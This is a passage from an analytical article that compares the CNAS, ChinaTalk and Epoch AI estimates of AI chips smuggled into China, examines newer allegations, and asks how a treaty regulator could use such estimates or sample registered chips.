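This happens because both sets contain a few very high results. For example, if each method has three equally likely results of 300,000, 600,000 and 1.5 million, each method's median is 600,000. Averaging every possible pair of results, one from each method, gives nine averages with a median of 900,000, because any pair that includes 1.5 million averages at least 900,000.

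Averaging also narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than the low end of either method alone. That would be reasonable if the methods' errors were unrelated and tended to cancel out. But if one method is sound and the other is badly wrong, averaging them makes the sound estimate less accurate. An analyst who didn't know which method to trust could pool the results instead of averaging them. The interval would then start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

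### Why the agreement between estimates is weak evidence

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published after the Super Micro indictment, extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives each median in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up to its total because the medians of uncertain quantities generally don't add up to the median of their sum.

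| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | Not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | Not covered | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90 per cent interval | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) | 194,000–1.3 million | 294,000–1.6 million |

The first two columns differ for 2024, although both start from CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips. Epoch AI treats many of these as older A100s and converts the total to about 103,000 H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk counted every chip as an H100. With Epoch AI's figure, ChinaTalk's total for both years would be 415,000.

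ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's estimate, and ChinaTalk used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers from CNAS, along with its usual range for sales per seller. Researchers behind the two earlier estimates also commented on Epoch AI's work. All three estimates relied on many of the same newspaper investigations, so they could all be too high if sellers exaggerated to those reporters.

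The two later estimates also both use the Super Micro allegations, which alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Later comparisons with Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips could be circular too, because those data have included the smuggling estimate since 30 April 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

ChinaTalk had another check on its figures. A colleague independently estimated China's total computing power from the needs of its AI models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But this match is weak evidence for the smuggling estimate, because smuggled chips make up only 16 per cent of the total and ChinaTalk's interval for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total would stay within that interval whether smuggling were zero or 1.3 million.

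The history of these estimates is another reason for caution. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, controlled chips would reach China that year. The jump to 140,000 in 2024 may be real, because until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as powerful as the restricted ones. Allen's industry sources also date large-scale H100 smuggling to early 2024. CNAS modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies that serve as fronts for large orders. IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* contains an earlier attempt to estimate how many chips such cloud companies could move before anyone publicly accused one.

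### Newer allegations

Epoch AI's list of cases ends in April 2026. In September, Juniewicz found a trade gap between Malaysia and China. This is a different kind of evidence, but the gap may include chips already on the list, so adding it to the list could count them twice.

A larger allegation came in November, when The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* described shipments of at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through companies linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. According to Grunewald, two people who know her said the companies moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* reports that most were H100s and H200s.

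The number could be misleading. The network also sold remote access to computing power, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the account did not establish how much hardware physically reached China. Grunewald also says it is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases, some of which Epoch AI has counted. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

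If all 240,000 chips reached China by the end of 2025 and none was already on Epoch AI's list, the known total would rise from 282,000 to 522,000 H100-equivalents. This one discovery would not be enough to tell whether authorities and reporters had found a much larger share than 25 per cent (522,000 is 79 per cent of 660,000) or smuggling was more common than Epoch AI thought. In the second case, with the same 20 per cent discount for inaccurate reports, the new chips would raise the 150,000 in the earlier calculation to about 340,000, and a detection rate of 25 per cent would then imply a total of almost 1.4 million.

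### Whether an estimate could support a finding of violation

One newly arrived chip in the forbidden country would be enough to show that someone had broken an export ban, so a treaty regulator would not need an estimate for that. To accuse a particular signatory, the regulator would need to know who had sold the chip and who had moved it, and a total of 660,000 doesn't identify either.

The accused government could also challenge the assumptions. If the regulator used a detection rate of 25 per cent, the government could argue for 80 per cent, which would cut the estimated total by more than two-thirds. The known cases are also open to dispute. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that the known cases set a minimum for the amount of smuggling, but Epoch AI says their total is neither a floor nor a ceiling, because courts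 have not tested most of the allegations. For one case, involving 1,776 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of the 282,000, Epoch AI could cite a plea deal indicating that the chips had reached China. The later guilty plea in the Super Micro case supports the largest allegation but does not establish how many chips were involved.

An estimate would be more useful for planning than for making accusations. A regulator deciding how much to spend on inspections, or estimating how much computing power a non-signatory might have, could not wait for proof of every shipment. When planning, it should take the high end of the range seriously, because underestimating a rival's chips could be harmful. Before making an accusation, it should count only chips it can trace.

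How much the uncertainty matters depends on the treaty's purpose. Under the 2025 draft, even the low end would be alarming, since 290,000 H100s working together could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about an hour. But the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and ChinaTalk questions how usable they are in large clusters, which Nvidia would not service. For a treaty meant to preserve a lead over China, the exact number matters more, because smuggling is a secondary source of chips for China at the low end but supplies most of the country's AI computing power at the high end.

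A regulator could reduce the uncertainty without guessing a detection rate by checking a random sample of registered chips. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If 3 per cent of registered chips were missing, a sample of 1,000 would typically put the share between 2 and 4 per cent. Epoch AI's range is much wider, with a high end more than five times its low end. Location checks by response time could make such samples affordable. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that the centre had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

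The sample would be less informative if some owners refused to take part. If 30 of the 1,000 chips were missing and the owners of another 50 refused, the share of missing chips in the sample could be from 3 to 8 per cent. Most refusals would probably come from countries outside the treaty, where smuggling is also harder to investigate.
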